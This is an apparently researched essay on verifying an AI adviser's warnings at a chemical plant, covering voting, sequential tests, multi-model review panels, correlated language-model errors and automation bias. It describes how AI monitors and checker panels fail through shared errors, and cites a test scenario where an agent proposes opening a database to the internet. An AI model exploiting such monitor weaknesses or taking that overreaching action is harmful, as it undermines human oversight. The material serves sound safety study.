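6. Act, dismiss or escalate. The technician reports a hot housing at 14:12, and the operator stops the reactor. If the evidence had been contradictory, the operator would have called the shift supervisor.
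7. Record the warning, the evidence, the decision and the reason. Maintenance staff later add what they found inside the pump.

The precaution and the deadline should be in place within the first minute or two, even though they come late in the list. Saving the readings first matters because a precaution can hide the fault. Vibration usually falls when a pump works less hard, so less vibration at 80% feed is poor evidence that the bearing is sound.

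Suppose that 80% of failing pumps have a hot housing, but only 10% of sound ones do, and that this holds whether or not the adviser has warned. A hot housing then multiplies the odds of a failure by eight and raises its probability from 4.5% to 28%, above the 10% threshold for a $500,000 stop. A cool housing lowers the probability to about 1.05%, so the operator can dismiss the warning. But if a stop cost only $50,000, the threshold would be 1%, and the operator should stop the plant even after a cool reading. The thermometer could not change that decision, so the operator should either use a better check or stop at once.

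The record also has to include dismissed warnings. If nobody inspects a pump after a dismissal, plant staff may count a true warning as a false alarm and come to trust the adviser too little.

### Five techniques and how they fail

A second sensor is the simplest source of new evidence. But if the two sensors disagree, the operator can't tell which is wrong. The redesigned MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX stays inactive when this happens, but inaction in the reactor might mean ignoring a real failure. Two sensors can also give the same wrong reading, for example because they are mounted on the same loose bracket.

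With three sensors, the plant can follow the majority, which engineers call two-out-of-three voting. The table assumes three monitors with independent errors, each with the adviser's 95% detection rate and 2% false-alarm rate, and a hazard in one shift out of 1,000.

| Rule for giving a warning | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Probability that a warning is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor alone | 95% | 2% | 4.5% |
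| At least one of three | 99.99% | 5.9% | 1.7% |
| At least two of three | 99.3% | 0.12% | 46% |
| All three | 85.7% | 0.0008% | 99% |

Two-out-of-three voting improves both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate, which is why it is popular. But the improvement depends on the monitors making errors independently. If a shared cause produces just a tenth of each monitor's false alarms, the probability that a majority warning is true drops from 46% to about 25%.

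A persistence filter ignores a signal until it has lasted for a set time. This removes brief glitches but delays real warnings, and it misses faults that come and go. If the filter requires five minutes of high vibration, a bearing that grinds for three minutes out of every ten will never trigger it.

Plausibility checks compare a reading with what physics predicts. If the reaction gives off a steady 100 kW and 2 kg of cooling water flows through the jacket each second, the water should warm by about 12 °C. If it warms by 24 °C, either the reaction is producing twice as much heat or only half as much water is flowing, and the operator needs to know in either case. These checks fail when a wrong value is plausible or when a real emergency looks impossible. A rule that dismissed any unusually fast temperature rise as a sensor fault could discard the first readings of a runaway reaction.

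The operator can also test the system to reveal the fault. *Robust Fault Diagnosis by Optimal Input Design for Self-sensing Systems* (2017) distinguishes passive diagnosis, which uses the signals the system normally produces, from active diagnosis, which injects a test signal solely to detect faults. In the reactor, the operator might raise the pump speed by 5% for a minute. Vibration from a worn bearing should change with the speed, whereas a constant offset in the sensor should not.

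The choice of test matters. *Bayesian Diagnosability and Active Fault Identification* (2025) gives an example of two distinct faults that a particular sequence of commands can't tell apart. Engineers can look for such cases beforehand. For spacecraft, *Applying Active Diagnosis to Space Systems by On-Board Control Procedures* (2019) describes a precomputed table that records, for each fault and each state of the diagnosis, whether any test plan could settle whether the fault is present. A plant with a similar table would not spend its few minutes on a test that can't settle the question. It would also have to rule out tests that are too risky, since extra speed might cause a failing bearing to seize.

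### Qantas Flight 72

On October 7, 2008, an Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth when it suddenly pitched nose-down, throwing most of the people without seat belts to the ceiling. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured. *In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, traces the accident to one of the aircraft's three air-data units, which had begun to send brief false values, or spikes, while the other two worked normally. The flight-control computers had a filter for such spikes, which combined voting among the units with a check on whether a discrepancy persisted.

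The filter compared the three measurements of the angle of attack 25 times a second. As the ATSB explains, it had these rules:

- If one value differed too much from the middle one for more than a second, the computers rejected that unit for the rest of the flight.
- As soon as sensor 1 or sensor 2 deviated, the computers ignored both and used the last good value for 1.2 seconds.
- When the 1.2 seconds were over, the computers accepted the current average of sensors 1 and 2 once, without comparing it with sensor 3 or limiting how far it could jump.

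A single short spike had no effect, and a lasting error led to rejection. But if the first spike lasted less than a second and another was present when the 1.2 seconds ran out, the false value passed the check.

Airbus reproduced the first pitch-down in simulation. Sensor 1 gave 50.6° and sensor 2 gave the true value of 2.3°, so their average was about 26°. The stall protection would have switched off if this input had been above 30°, but averaging the absurd reading with the true one had produced a plausible value. The computers reacted as if the aircraft were close to a stall and moved the elevators 10° nose-down. For about 1.8 seconds, the pilots' controls did not affect the aircraft's pitch.

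Airbus had chosen 1.2 seconds because that was the longest the aircraft could rely on an old value in a dynamic manoeuvre. The deadline was reasonable, but when it expired, the aircraft defaulted to using an unchecked reading.

Airbus had designed the filter to fix a problem found on a test flight in December 1991, when two sensors on the same side of an A340 were temporarily wrong and outvoted the correct one on the other side. The redesigned algorithm added the 1.2-second hold. In its safety assessment, Airbus concluded that the filter could cope with spikes from a single unit, but it did not identify the case of two spikes 1.2 seconds apart. The unit's manufacturer had not included repeated, undetected spikes as a possible failure in its analysis. A330s and A340s flew more than 28 million hours with only this one known accident of the kind, so ordinary testing had little chance of finding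 the flaw.

The eventual solution, described in ATSB's *Angle or attack processing algorithm*, removed the hold. The new software also monitors whether each sensor's values oscillate and, if they do, rejects the unit for the rest of the flight. A plant could likewise consider its adviser's recent behaviour as well as its latest warning. If the adviser gives and withdraws the same warning three times in an hour, the operator should treat the pattern as a sign of a fault in the adviser, the sensor or the pump, rather than as three separate false alarms.

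### Requiring evidence with a warning

A check is quicker if the checker doesn't have to gather the evidence. In *Certified Control*, a self-driving design, the primary controller must justify its commands by submitting a certificate. The certificate contains the proposed action, sensor readings that support it and, if needed, an interpretation such as "the nearest obstacle is 100 metres away". The sensors sign their readings cryptographically, so the controller cannot invent or alter them. A small trusted program then checks the certificate. This works because finding good evidence can be much harder than confirming it.

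In snow, a laser scanner picks up reflections from the flakes, which a simple monitor may mistake for an obstacle. In the paper's design, the controller filters out the snow, which is the difficult part, and submits the remaining points to the checker. The checker only confirms that these points cover the lane ahead without large gaps. It needed 82 lines of code, compared with 2,231 for the controller's part, and ran in tens of milliseconds.

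The researchers tested this on a small racecar, with confetti standing in for snow and plastic cables for fallen branches. They made the controller wrongly discard the cables as snow. This left a gap in the submitted points, so the checker rejected the certificate.

The evidence standard limits how strong the guarantee is. One setting in the paper rules out obstacles at least 90 cm wide at 96 metres, which covers a car but not a motorcycle. The laser data also can't distinguish a paper bag from a rock of the same size. Certificates for lane markings were weaker still, because a faded line could make the checker reject a correct answer.

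The reactor's adviser could supply a certificate with some of its warnings. The certificate would include every vibration reading from the past ten minutes, signed and time-stamped by the sensor, and name the limit they exceed. The checker would confirm the signatures, the times and that the readings exceed the limit. It would also confirm that no reading is missing, because the adviser could otherwise submit three genuine, signed spikes and leave out hundreds of normal values.

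Other warnings don't fit this format. If the adviser bases a warning on a technician's note about an odd noise, a checker can confirm that the note exists but not that the noise means bearing wear. If a forecast is based on several weak signals, none of which exceeds a limit, a checker can confirm the signals but not the forecast. *Certified Control* acknowledges that some correct conclusions are hard to check. A plant that dismissed every warning without a certificate would lose many of the warnings it installed a language model to provide.

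The plant can avoid this by requiring proof, as the paper does, from the component that proposes to proceed. After a warning that the adviser cannot certify, the arbiter could request signed flow and temperature readings from the controller showing that the emergency cooling is still adequate. If the controller can't provide them, the arbiter lowers the load. These readings would not show how long the bearing will last, so the controller would have to provide new ones every few minutes until someone had inspected the pump.

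### Letting evidence accumulate

Repeating a check raises the chance of a false alarm. If a check wrongly flags a sound pump 5% of the time, and the operator runs it 20 times with independent errors, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Sequential tests solve this problem by keeping a running score, with one limit for the whole series.

Suppose a vibration reading is high 60% of the time if the bearing is failing and 20% of the time if it is sound. The score starts at 1. A high reading triples it, because a failing bearing is three times as likely to produce one. A normal reading halves it, because a failing bearing produces one 40% of the time and a sound bearing 80%. If the bearing is sound, the average multiplier is 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1, so the score does not grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that a sound bearing's score *ever* reaches 20 is then at most 1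 in 20, however long the test runs.

If the first five readings are high, high, normal, high and high, the score goes to 3, 9, 4.5, 13.5 and then 40.5, and the fifth reading triggers the alarm. A failing bearing would take about nine readings on average to trigger it. At one reading a minute, that is too slow for the seven-minute limit that applies when a stop costs $50,000, but fast enough for the 47-minute limit.

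*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to language-model agents. A second model, the verifier, scores an agent's work after every step, and the test is meant to identify as early as possible whether the run will end in a wrong answer. The test's running score is the probability of the verifier's scores so far in a failing run, divided by their probability in a successful one.

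Nobody knows these probabilities exactly, so the researchers estimate their ratio from recorded runs. With an estimated ratio, the limit of 1/0.05 = 20 is no longer guaranteed to work, so they take a separate set of successful runs, note the highest score each one reached, and set the limit so that few new successful runs should exceed it.

With the paper's settings, guaranteeing that false alarms stay below 5% requires at least 116 successful runs for setting the limit, and keeping them below 1% requires 765. With fewer runs, the test never raises an alarm. The guarantee also holds only if new runs resemble the recorded ones, so a change of task, agent or verifier requires new data.

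The method can bound missed failures instead of false alarms, though this would be impractical for the reactor. A plant with three shifts a day could record 765 sound shifts in under nine months, but it would need more than a century to record 116 pump failures at a rate of one per 1,000 shifts.

Sadhuka and colleagues tested the method with three agents on six sets of mathematics and general questions. On questions that require combining several facts, with a permitted false-alarm rate of 40%, the method detected 78% of failing runs and gave false alarms in 31% of successful ones. Using the verifier's scores directly detected 84% of failing runs but gave false alarms in 60% of successful ones. On a set of mathematics problems, stopping doubtful runs early preserved 86% of the agent's original accuracy and reduced the text it generated by 16%.

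These results show that the method can keep the false alarm rate within a set limit, but not that it would detect much at the limits a reactor needs. In the earlier example, those limits were 9.4% or 0.86%, depending on the cost of a stop.

Similar tests can check whether the machinery still behaves like the mathematical model its safety proof depends on. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that tracks a quantity that should fall on average, such as a robot's distance from its target, and raises an alarm when there is enough evidence that it doesn't. The bound on false alarms holds however long the system runs, but the monitor must be given in advance the most the quantity could fall in a single step.

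Small discrepancies can take a long time to detect. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a robot's moves to the right should succeed 65% to 85% of the time according to the model, but wind raises the actual rate to 95%. The paper's sample bet multiplies the score by 1.1 after a success and by 0.4 after a slip, so the score would typically take about 67 moves to reach 20. Better-designed bets are faster, and in 925 tests the paper's own design generally detected mismatches sooner than earlier monitors.

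### A vote before the change

The plant can also check the proposed response to a warning. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) does this for AI agents that manage cloud computing systems. In one example, an agent has to fix a database connection and proposes opening the database to the whole internet. The agent has permission to change the firewall and the command is valid, so conventional controls may let it through.

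In this design, the agent submits the proposed change together with its evidence. Two to seven other models review it, depending on the risk. They have different roles, such as security auditor or backup specialist, and come from different model families. They can read relevant system information but cannot change anything. Each casts a signed vote tied to that exact change, that evidence and the current numbered state of the system. If the state changes, the approval expires. A separate gate carries out the change only if the weighted total of approvals is high enough and no reviewer in a critical role has confidently objected.

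He and Yu tested the design on invented scenarios, some based on public incidents. When the agent reviewed its own proposals, it approved 18.5% of the unsafe ones, while the mixed panel approved 0.3%, about two out of 600 trials. The panel also blocked fewer safe changes, 3.1% compared with 8.7%. The median delay ranged from 1.45 seconds for low-risk changes to 4.12 seconds for high-risk ones.

The number of reviewers alone did not produce this improvement. A panel of the same size that used a single model approved 21% of the unsafe changes, no better than the agent on its own. Removing the veto from the mixed panel raised its unsafe approval rate to 3.7%. In a simulation that made the reviewers' errors fully correlated, the rate rose to 8.4%.

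The scenarios came from templates, He and Yu decided which changes counted as unsafe, and none of the scenarios involved physical machinery. A four-second vote would fit easily into the reactor's 30-minute check, for example before the plant switches to a different cooling loop, but it would be far too slow for a car that has to brake.

### Warnings that crews must obey at once

Checking a warning can be dangerous because it delays the response, which is one reason pilots must obey the collision-avoidance device TCAS at once. At Überlingen, the crews had about 36 seconds to respond. If a pilot takes five seconds to react and then climbs at 25 feet per second, the aircraft gains 775 feet in that time, but only 525 feet if the crew first spends ten seconds checking.

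Terrain warnings call for the same response. In cloud or at night, pilots can't see whether there is a mountain ahead, so they climb first and investigate afterwards.

Immediate action makes sense when a check would use up much of the remaining time, the available evidence is poorer than the warning, and a false alarm would do little harm. The harm a false alarm would do can change during a flight. According to the ATSB, the A330's stall protection acted immediately when the aircraft was more than 500 feet above the ground. Below that height, where pushing the nose down is much more dangerous, the high reading had to last two seconds. Since the computers rejected a sensor after one second of disagreement, spikes like those on Flight 72 could not have triggered the protection near the ground.

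Engineers check warnings of this kind in advance. They test the warning against recorded and staged dangers, measure how often it is wrong, choose a single response and train crews to carry it out. The flight tests of the F-16's Auto GCAS served this purpose. Advance checks can still miss ways a system might fail. Airbus aimed for a probability below one in a billion per flight hour that false data would cause a nose-down command like the one on Flight 72. Its analysis found that this could happen only if two units failed together, but the accident happened in a different way.

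In the reactor, the fallback controller should act without further checks when two of three meters show that the coolant has stopped. It should treat the language model's warnings the same way only if tests show they are reliable enough. If a stop costs $500,000, stopping at every warning pays only when the false-alarm rate is below 0.86%. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 350 fault-free shifts in a row without a false warning, or nearly four months of operation. Engineers would also have to stage pump failures to measure the model's detection rate, and repeat both tests whenever they replaced the model.

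## Errors the controller and the advisory model share

The reactor calculation assumed that the check and the adviser make errors independently, so a confirming check raised the probability of a cooling failure from 4.5% to about 46%. If the checker is instead a second language model with much the same training, and it repeats half of the adviser's false alarms, a confirmed warning is true only about 8% of the time. Of 10,000 warnings from the adviser, about 454 are true, and the checker confirms 409 of these. It also confirms 4,773 of the 9,546 false warnings, so 409 of the 5,182 confirmed warnings are true.

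This is below the 10% threshold for a $500,000 stop. The plant should keep running whatever the checker reports, so the check is worth nothing. An ordinary accuracy test would not reveal the problem, because the checker can still detect 90% of hazards and give false alarms in 5% of harmless shifts, even when many of those false alarms occur in the same shifts as the adviser's.

| Share of the adviser's false alarms that the checker repeats | Probability of a hazard after the checker confirms | Value of the check if a stop costs $50,000 | Value of the check if a stop costs $500,000 |
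|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (independent) | 46% | $22,900 | $160,000 |
| 10% | 30% | $20,500 | $136,100 |
| 25% | 15% | $13,300 | $64,500 |
| 50% | 8% | $1,400 | $0 |

When a stop costs $500,000, the check loses all its value once the checker repeats about 39% of the false alarms.

The two models can also miss the same hazard. The adviser misses 5% of hazards, or about one every 20,000 shifts. If the controller independently notices 90% of the hazards the adviser misses, both models overlook a hazard once in 200,000 shifts. If the controller instead notices only half of them, this happens once in 40,000 shifts. Shared misses are harder to deal with than shared false alarms because no warning prompts a check.

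### Shared inputs and shared reasoning

Two models can make the same error because they receive the same bad data or because they draw the same wrong conclusion from good data. In the reactor plant, the controller learned on a simulator and the adviser learned mostly from text, so their reasoning probably has little in common. But both read the same coolant flow meter. If deposits make the meter read too high, the controller's data show ample cooling and the adviser finds nothing unusual. A third model from another company would make the same mistake if it used the same meter.

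Shared reasoning is more likely when the checker is another language model. Suppose many maintenance manuals describe a certain vibration pattern as a sign of bearing wear, but on this pump the pattern comes from harmless resonance in the pipes. Two models trained on those manuals could give the same false alarm from accurate readings. A second vibration sensor would not help, because it would measure the same vibration.

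Shared instructions can cause both models to miss the same data or draw the same wrong conclusion. If engineers tell both models to ignore readings from the first ten minutes after start-up, both lose the same data. If they tell both models that a housing temperature below 80 °C is always safe, both may dismiss the same failing bearing.

Engineers can look for the cause of a shared error by replaying a recorded incident. They first correct the faulty readings and run both models again. If the error disappears, the faulty readings caused it. If both models repeat it, the engineers can change the instructions and run the models once more. An error that remains after both changes probably comes from the models' training.

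### The common-cause fraction

Reliability engineers call it a common-cause failure when one cause makes supposedly separate systems fail together. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, distinguish the root cause from the coupling factor, the shared property that exposes several components to that cause. In their example, two pressure sensors miss a dangerous pressure because solids have plugged the connection they share, or because someone has miscalibrated both. Other coupling factors include shared software, maintenance staff, procedures and location.

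The common-cause fraction, written β, is the share of a component's failures that come from a common cause. If each of two components fails with probability *q*, the probability that both fail is approximately

β*q* + [(1 − β)*q*]²

With *q* = 0.0001 and β = 5%, the first term is 0.000005 and the second is about 0.00000001. Joint failure is therefore about 500 times as likely as it would be if the two components were independent. With three components, any two of which can cause harm by failing together, as in Mobileye's design, the probability of such a failure would be at most 0.00000003 if the components were independent. The common cause again contributes 0.000005, about 170 times as much. This amount is the same in both arrangements because, as Rausand and Lundteigen point out, the β model assumes that a common cause disables every component.

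This limits what redundancy can achieve. Adding a fourth component does not reduce the first term. Making each component ten times as reliable reduces the second term a hundredfold but the first only tenfold.

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, has a 37-question checklist for estimating β. The checklist gives values from 0.5% to 5% for the logic and from 1% to 10% for sensors and for final elements such as valves. Even at 0.5%, joint failure in the example would be about 50 times as likely as under independence. Rausand and Lundteigen report complaints that many of the questions are ambiguous and the scores unexplained. For two similar language models, β could be far outside these ranges. In the reactor example, the checker repeats 50% of the adviser's false alarms.

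### Programs written independently

In N-version programming, separate teams write programs from the same specification, and the system uses the majority's output. The system should be very reliable if the programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested whether they do in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), and doubts about independence in software go back to that experiment.

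Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine wrote 27 programs without discussing the work. Each program had to use simulated radar data to decide whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. After a program passed 200 random tests, the researchers ran it on a million more and compared its output with that of a thoroughly tested reference program.

The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the failures had been independent, the individual failure rates would have produced about 126 such inputs. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

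About half of the faults occurred in more than one program, and a preliminary analysis found that each of these shared faults occurred in programs from both universities. Some of the faults were mistakes in geometry. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot one of these cases.

Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. Or compilers and testing may catch the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones. If so, further testing could make the remaining errors rarer but also more alike. Knight and Leveson caution that their result might not extend to other programs. They conclude only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts, not that it never works.

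Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 attempts, of which 48 passed the 200 tests. On the million further inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected under independence. Using different languages did not prevent this, since 81 of the 146 cross-language pairs whose failures could be compared failed on exactly the same inputs. The most common mistake was to calculate the circle passing through three points when the specification required the smallest circle containing them, which is sometimes different.

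Majority voting still reduced the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, and the maximum from 10,469 to 419. But about 32% of the groups failed on some inputs, with an average of about 416 failures each. Voting evidently removed the errors that only one program made and left the error that two or more members shared.

### Language models that make the same mistakes

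Language models also tend to make the same mistakes when they answer questions. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Across 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if the models had chosen at random among the wrong answers. In a second set of 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figures were 42% and 13%.

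Some wrong answers are more plausible than others, so even quite different models would disagree less than the random figure suggests. But when a plant relies on one model to check another, it matters little whether a shared mistake comes from the models or from a misleading question.

Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed on more errors. More accurate models also agreed on more errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. In the 71-model set, an increase of one standard deviation in one model's accuracy was associated with about 5.5 percentage points more agreement, compared with about 2 points for being from the same company.

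In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) also found that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable. They divided 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in the same band. Their measure subtracts the agreement expected by chance, since two independent models that are each right 90% of the time would both be right on 81% of questions. The remaining similarity was greater among the more accurate models.

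Nine models acting as judges also gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a much larger Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice versions of the questions, 51% to 41%. Goel's team measured similarity only on multiple-choice questions and did not establish why errors converge.

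Newer models answering open-ended questions also fail together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on the same 17 problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model based on the correlation between pairs of models predicted that they would all fail on about 2.1%. With only 17 shared failures, the true rate could plausibly be from 3% to 8%, but the result shows that pairwise correlations can understate how often a whole group fails. A system that selects one of the models' answers, by voting or otherwise, cannot be right when all of them are wrong.

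Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated how many independent votes a panel of models is worth. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences relate, such as whether one contradicts the other. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. The number of effective votes is

*k* ÷ [1 + (*k* − 1) × correlation]

where *k* is the number of models. For the panel, this is 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. By the same formula, two such models are worth about 1.4 votes, and even an unlimited number would be worth only about 2.6.

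When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas they would have been right 99.99% of the time if their errors were independent. The panel was only 0.2 percentage points more accurate than its best member on this set of sentences, and it was less accurate than its best member on two other sets. Answers were scored against the majority view of 100 people, and people disagree about many of these sentences, so some of the apparent errors may be reasonable readings. But the panel was again worth only about two independent votes on a different task, choosing the better of two responses.

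### Looking inside the models

If two models give the same wrong answer for different internal reasons, inspecting their internal activity could reveal errors that comparing their answers would miss. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) tested this with 15 open-weight models from five families. Pairs of models judged whether claims from five datasets were true. For each model, the researchers also trained probes, which are small classifiers that use the model's internal activity to predict whether a claim is true.

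They measured false agreement, the share of false claims that both members of a pair accept. If the two accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, then

false agreement = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ × √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)] × √[*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap due to correlation. Reading one type of probe instead of the models' answers reduced false agreement from 13.3% to 9.1%, after the researchers adjusted the answers so that both methods accepted the same number of claims. Nearly all of the improvement was in the first term, which fell from 9.3% to 5.4% because the probes were more accurate than the answers. Their errors were no more independent, and the second term barely changed, from 4.0% to 3.7%.

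Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 with this type of probe, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, false agreement rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. The rate for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a model's family is a poor predictor of how many errors it will share with another model.

The formula also applies to false alarms in the reactor. If the adviser's false-alarm rate is 2% and the checker's is 5%, a checker that repeats half of the adviser's false alarms has a correlation of about 0.29 with it. If changing the checker's family lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, as in the study, the probability of a hazard after a confirmation would rise from 6.7% to 8.7%. Reaching the 10% threshold would require a correlation below about 0.22. The plant's real correlation could be quite different,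 since the study used general claims and its models made far more errors than the reactor's models are assumed to make.

Gorbett and colleagues also describe a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Engineers could ask each model separately whether the pump will last the shift and whether it will fail during the shift. If both models answer yes to both questions, they must share an error. But if both wrongly say that the pump will last and won't fail, their answers are consistent and the test misses the error. In the study, the test caught between 30% and 78% of the models' shared errors after the researchers corrected for a tendency to answer yes.

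### Making the checker more independent

The plant can count shared false alarms by running both models on the same recorded shifts. At a 2% false-alarm rate, the adviser would give about 50 false alarms in 2,500 sound shifts, or a little over two years of records. If the checker repeated no more than about a dozen of these, engineers could be reasonably confident that the true share was below the 39% limit. Shared misses are much harder to measure because pump failures are rare.

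Choosing an advisory model from a different family is the easiest change, and it is clearly better than using a second copy of the same model. In the cloud-computing test described earlier, a mixed panel approved far fewer unsafe changes than a panel of copies. Chen found that when models were equally good, a diverse group beat a group with similar errors. But Kohli's seven families were worth only about two independent votes, so agreement from another company's model should not count as independent confirmation.

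Another sensor helps when the shared error comes from the input, but it should not simply duplicate the first. Two flow meters of the same type in the same stretch of pipe can both read high because of the same deposits. An infrared thermometer pointed at the pump is less likely to be wrong at the same time as the flow meter.

Checking the adviser with a physical model can reduce the reasoning they share. For example, a program could calculate from the temperatures and coolant flow whether the cooling is removing as much heat as the reaction produces. Its errors would come from its equations and assumptions, such as the assumption that the cooling jacket is clean, and misleading maintenance manuals would not affect it. But it would still share the adviser's error if it took the flow from the same faulty meter, so the best checker has both a different method and its own sensor.

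A simple rule, such as sounding an alarm when the pump housing stays above 90 °C for two minutes, is also unlikely to share a language model's misconceptions. Engineers can test it thoroughly, but it will miss any failure that does not heat the housing. Rausand and Lundteigen add that some industries avoid mixing different kinds of equipment because the extra complexity can lead to maintenance errors.

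### The price of a weaker checker

A more independent checker may also make more errors. Suppose two models each wrongly accept 10% of false claims, and their errors have a correlation of 0.36. Both models would then accept the same 4.2% of false claims. Replacing one with an equally accurate model from another family, whose errors have a correlation of 0.26 with the remaining model's, would reduce this to 3.3%. But if the replacement wrongly accepted 15% of false claims, the gain would disappear.

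A much less accurate check can be more valuable if its errors are sufficiently independent of the adviser's. Suppose the reactor's simple rule detects only 70% of real hazards and gives a false alarm in 10% of harmless cases, but its errors are independent of the adviser's. After the adviser's warning, an alarm from the rule raises the probability of a hazard to 25%. If a stop costs $500,000, this check is worth about $95,000, while the more accurate language model that repeats half of the adviser's false alarms is worth nothing.

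The result is different if a stop costs $50,000. An all-clear from the rule leaves a 1.6% chance of a hazard, which is above the 1% threshold, so the plant should stop whatever the rule indicates. The language model is then slightly better, at about $1,400, although stopping at once would be nearly as good. The rule also gives too many false alarms for continuous use. Over 1,000 shifts, it would give about 100 false alarms if it ran in every shift, but would confirm only about two false warnings if it ran only after a warning from the adviser.

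## Deference to a trusted system in people and in AI orchestrators

An independent checker is useful only if whoever receives its result acts on it. The calculations so far assumed that the plant weighs each warning correctly, but people and language models often defer to a source, following it because of its standing and not its evidence. Deference can lead an operator to obey a wrong adviser, or a system to side with a trusted controller against an adviser that is right.

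### Obeying alarms and relying on silence

An operator can depend on the reactor's adviser by obeying its alarms, or by paying less attention to the gauges as long as no warning appears. Following a wrong prompt despite contrary evidence is a commission error, and missing a problem because the adviser gave no warning is an omission error.

*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) summarises the standard terms. Over-reliance is called misuse, and under-reliance is called disuse. Reliance is calibrated when trust matches how reliable the automation is in the given situation. A fair test therefore has to measure both whether people catch errors and whether they leave correct output alone, since a person who rejected everything would catch every error.

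Obeying a false alarm is not always over-reliance, because a stop that causes little disruption can be worthwhile even when most warnings are false. But it would be over-reliance to stop when a dependable gauge in plain view showed that nothing was wrong.

An adviser's false alarms give the operator a reason to respond less, and its misses give the operator a reason to watch the gauges more. *Automation Error Bias, Trust, and Dependence Behaviors* (Jackson, Sato and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier work found these two kinds of error affect behaviour asymmetrically. The study used a simulated drone task to investigate whether this is because one kind is easier to notice or because of its effect on trust. In the reactor, a false alarm that spoils a batch is obvious the same day, but a miss may leave no trace if a technician happens to replace the bearing in time. Operators could therefore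 come to distrust the alarms while still assuming that no alarm means no fault.

### Experiments with an imperfect aid

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick showed in *Does automation bias decision-making?* that people with an imperfect automated aid make both omission and commission errors. Skitka describes such an experiment in detail in *Automation*, a report to NASA.

Eighty students flew eight short simulated flights. They used a joystick to follow a moving target and pressed buttons when the aircraft passed a marker on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. Half of them also had an aid that announced these events and recommended a response. These students knew the aid could be wrong and the map and gauges were always accurate. Across 100 events, the aid missed six and gave a wrong instruction six times.

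| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Unannounced events missed, out of 6 | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions obeyed, out of 6 | 3.92 | Not applicable |
| Correct responses to the 88 other events | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The aid improved the total score, adding about 11 correct responses on the 88 ordinary events and losing about six on the 12 events where it failed. But if a mistake on those 12 events had been more than about 1.8 times as serious as an ordinary mistake, the students would have been better off without the aid. This matters in a plant, where the hazards that an adviser misses may be the unusual and serious ones.

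The results also suggest how reliably an adviser must detect hazards for people to miss fewer with it than without it. Students without the aid missed 3% of the six critical events, while students with it missed 41%. If people respond to every true alarm but miss 41% of the hazards that the adviser misses, an adviser with a 95% detection rate leaves 2% of hazards unnoticed. One with an 80% detection rate leaves 8% unnoticed, which is worse than having no adviser. The break-even detection rate is about 93%. The figure for a real control room would differ, because few operators could notice 97% of rare faults over months of quiet shifts, and they might watch a poor adviser more closely.

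The students underestimated the aid, thinking on average that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%. Those who felt it had relieved them of responsibility for an event tended to make more errors of both kinds. This fits a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises as explaining over-reliance by how people divide their attention.

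In a second experiment with 144 students, Skitka had some work in pairs, told some that they must verify every instruction from the aid, and showed some the word "Verify" beside each instruction. None of these measures significantly reduced omission or commission errors. Training that explained both kinds of error reduced only commission errors. Students who received it obeyed 2.59 of six wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.84 after the normal training, but they missed just as many unannounced events.

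### How well the human findings hold up

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that over-reliance persists with newer AI tools, and that its size and duration seem to depend on the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result. The evidence is weaker for experts. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine tested paid online workers on tasks they had no stake in, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four that found no bias tested experts on tasks from their own work.

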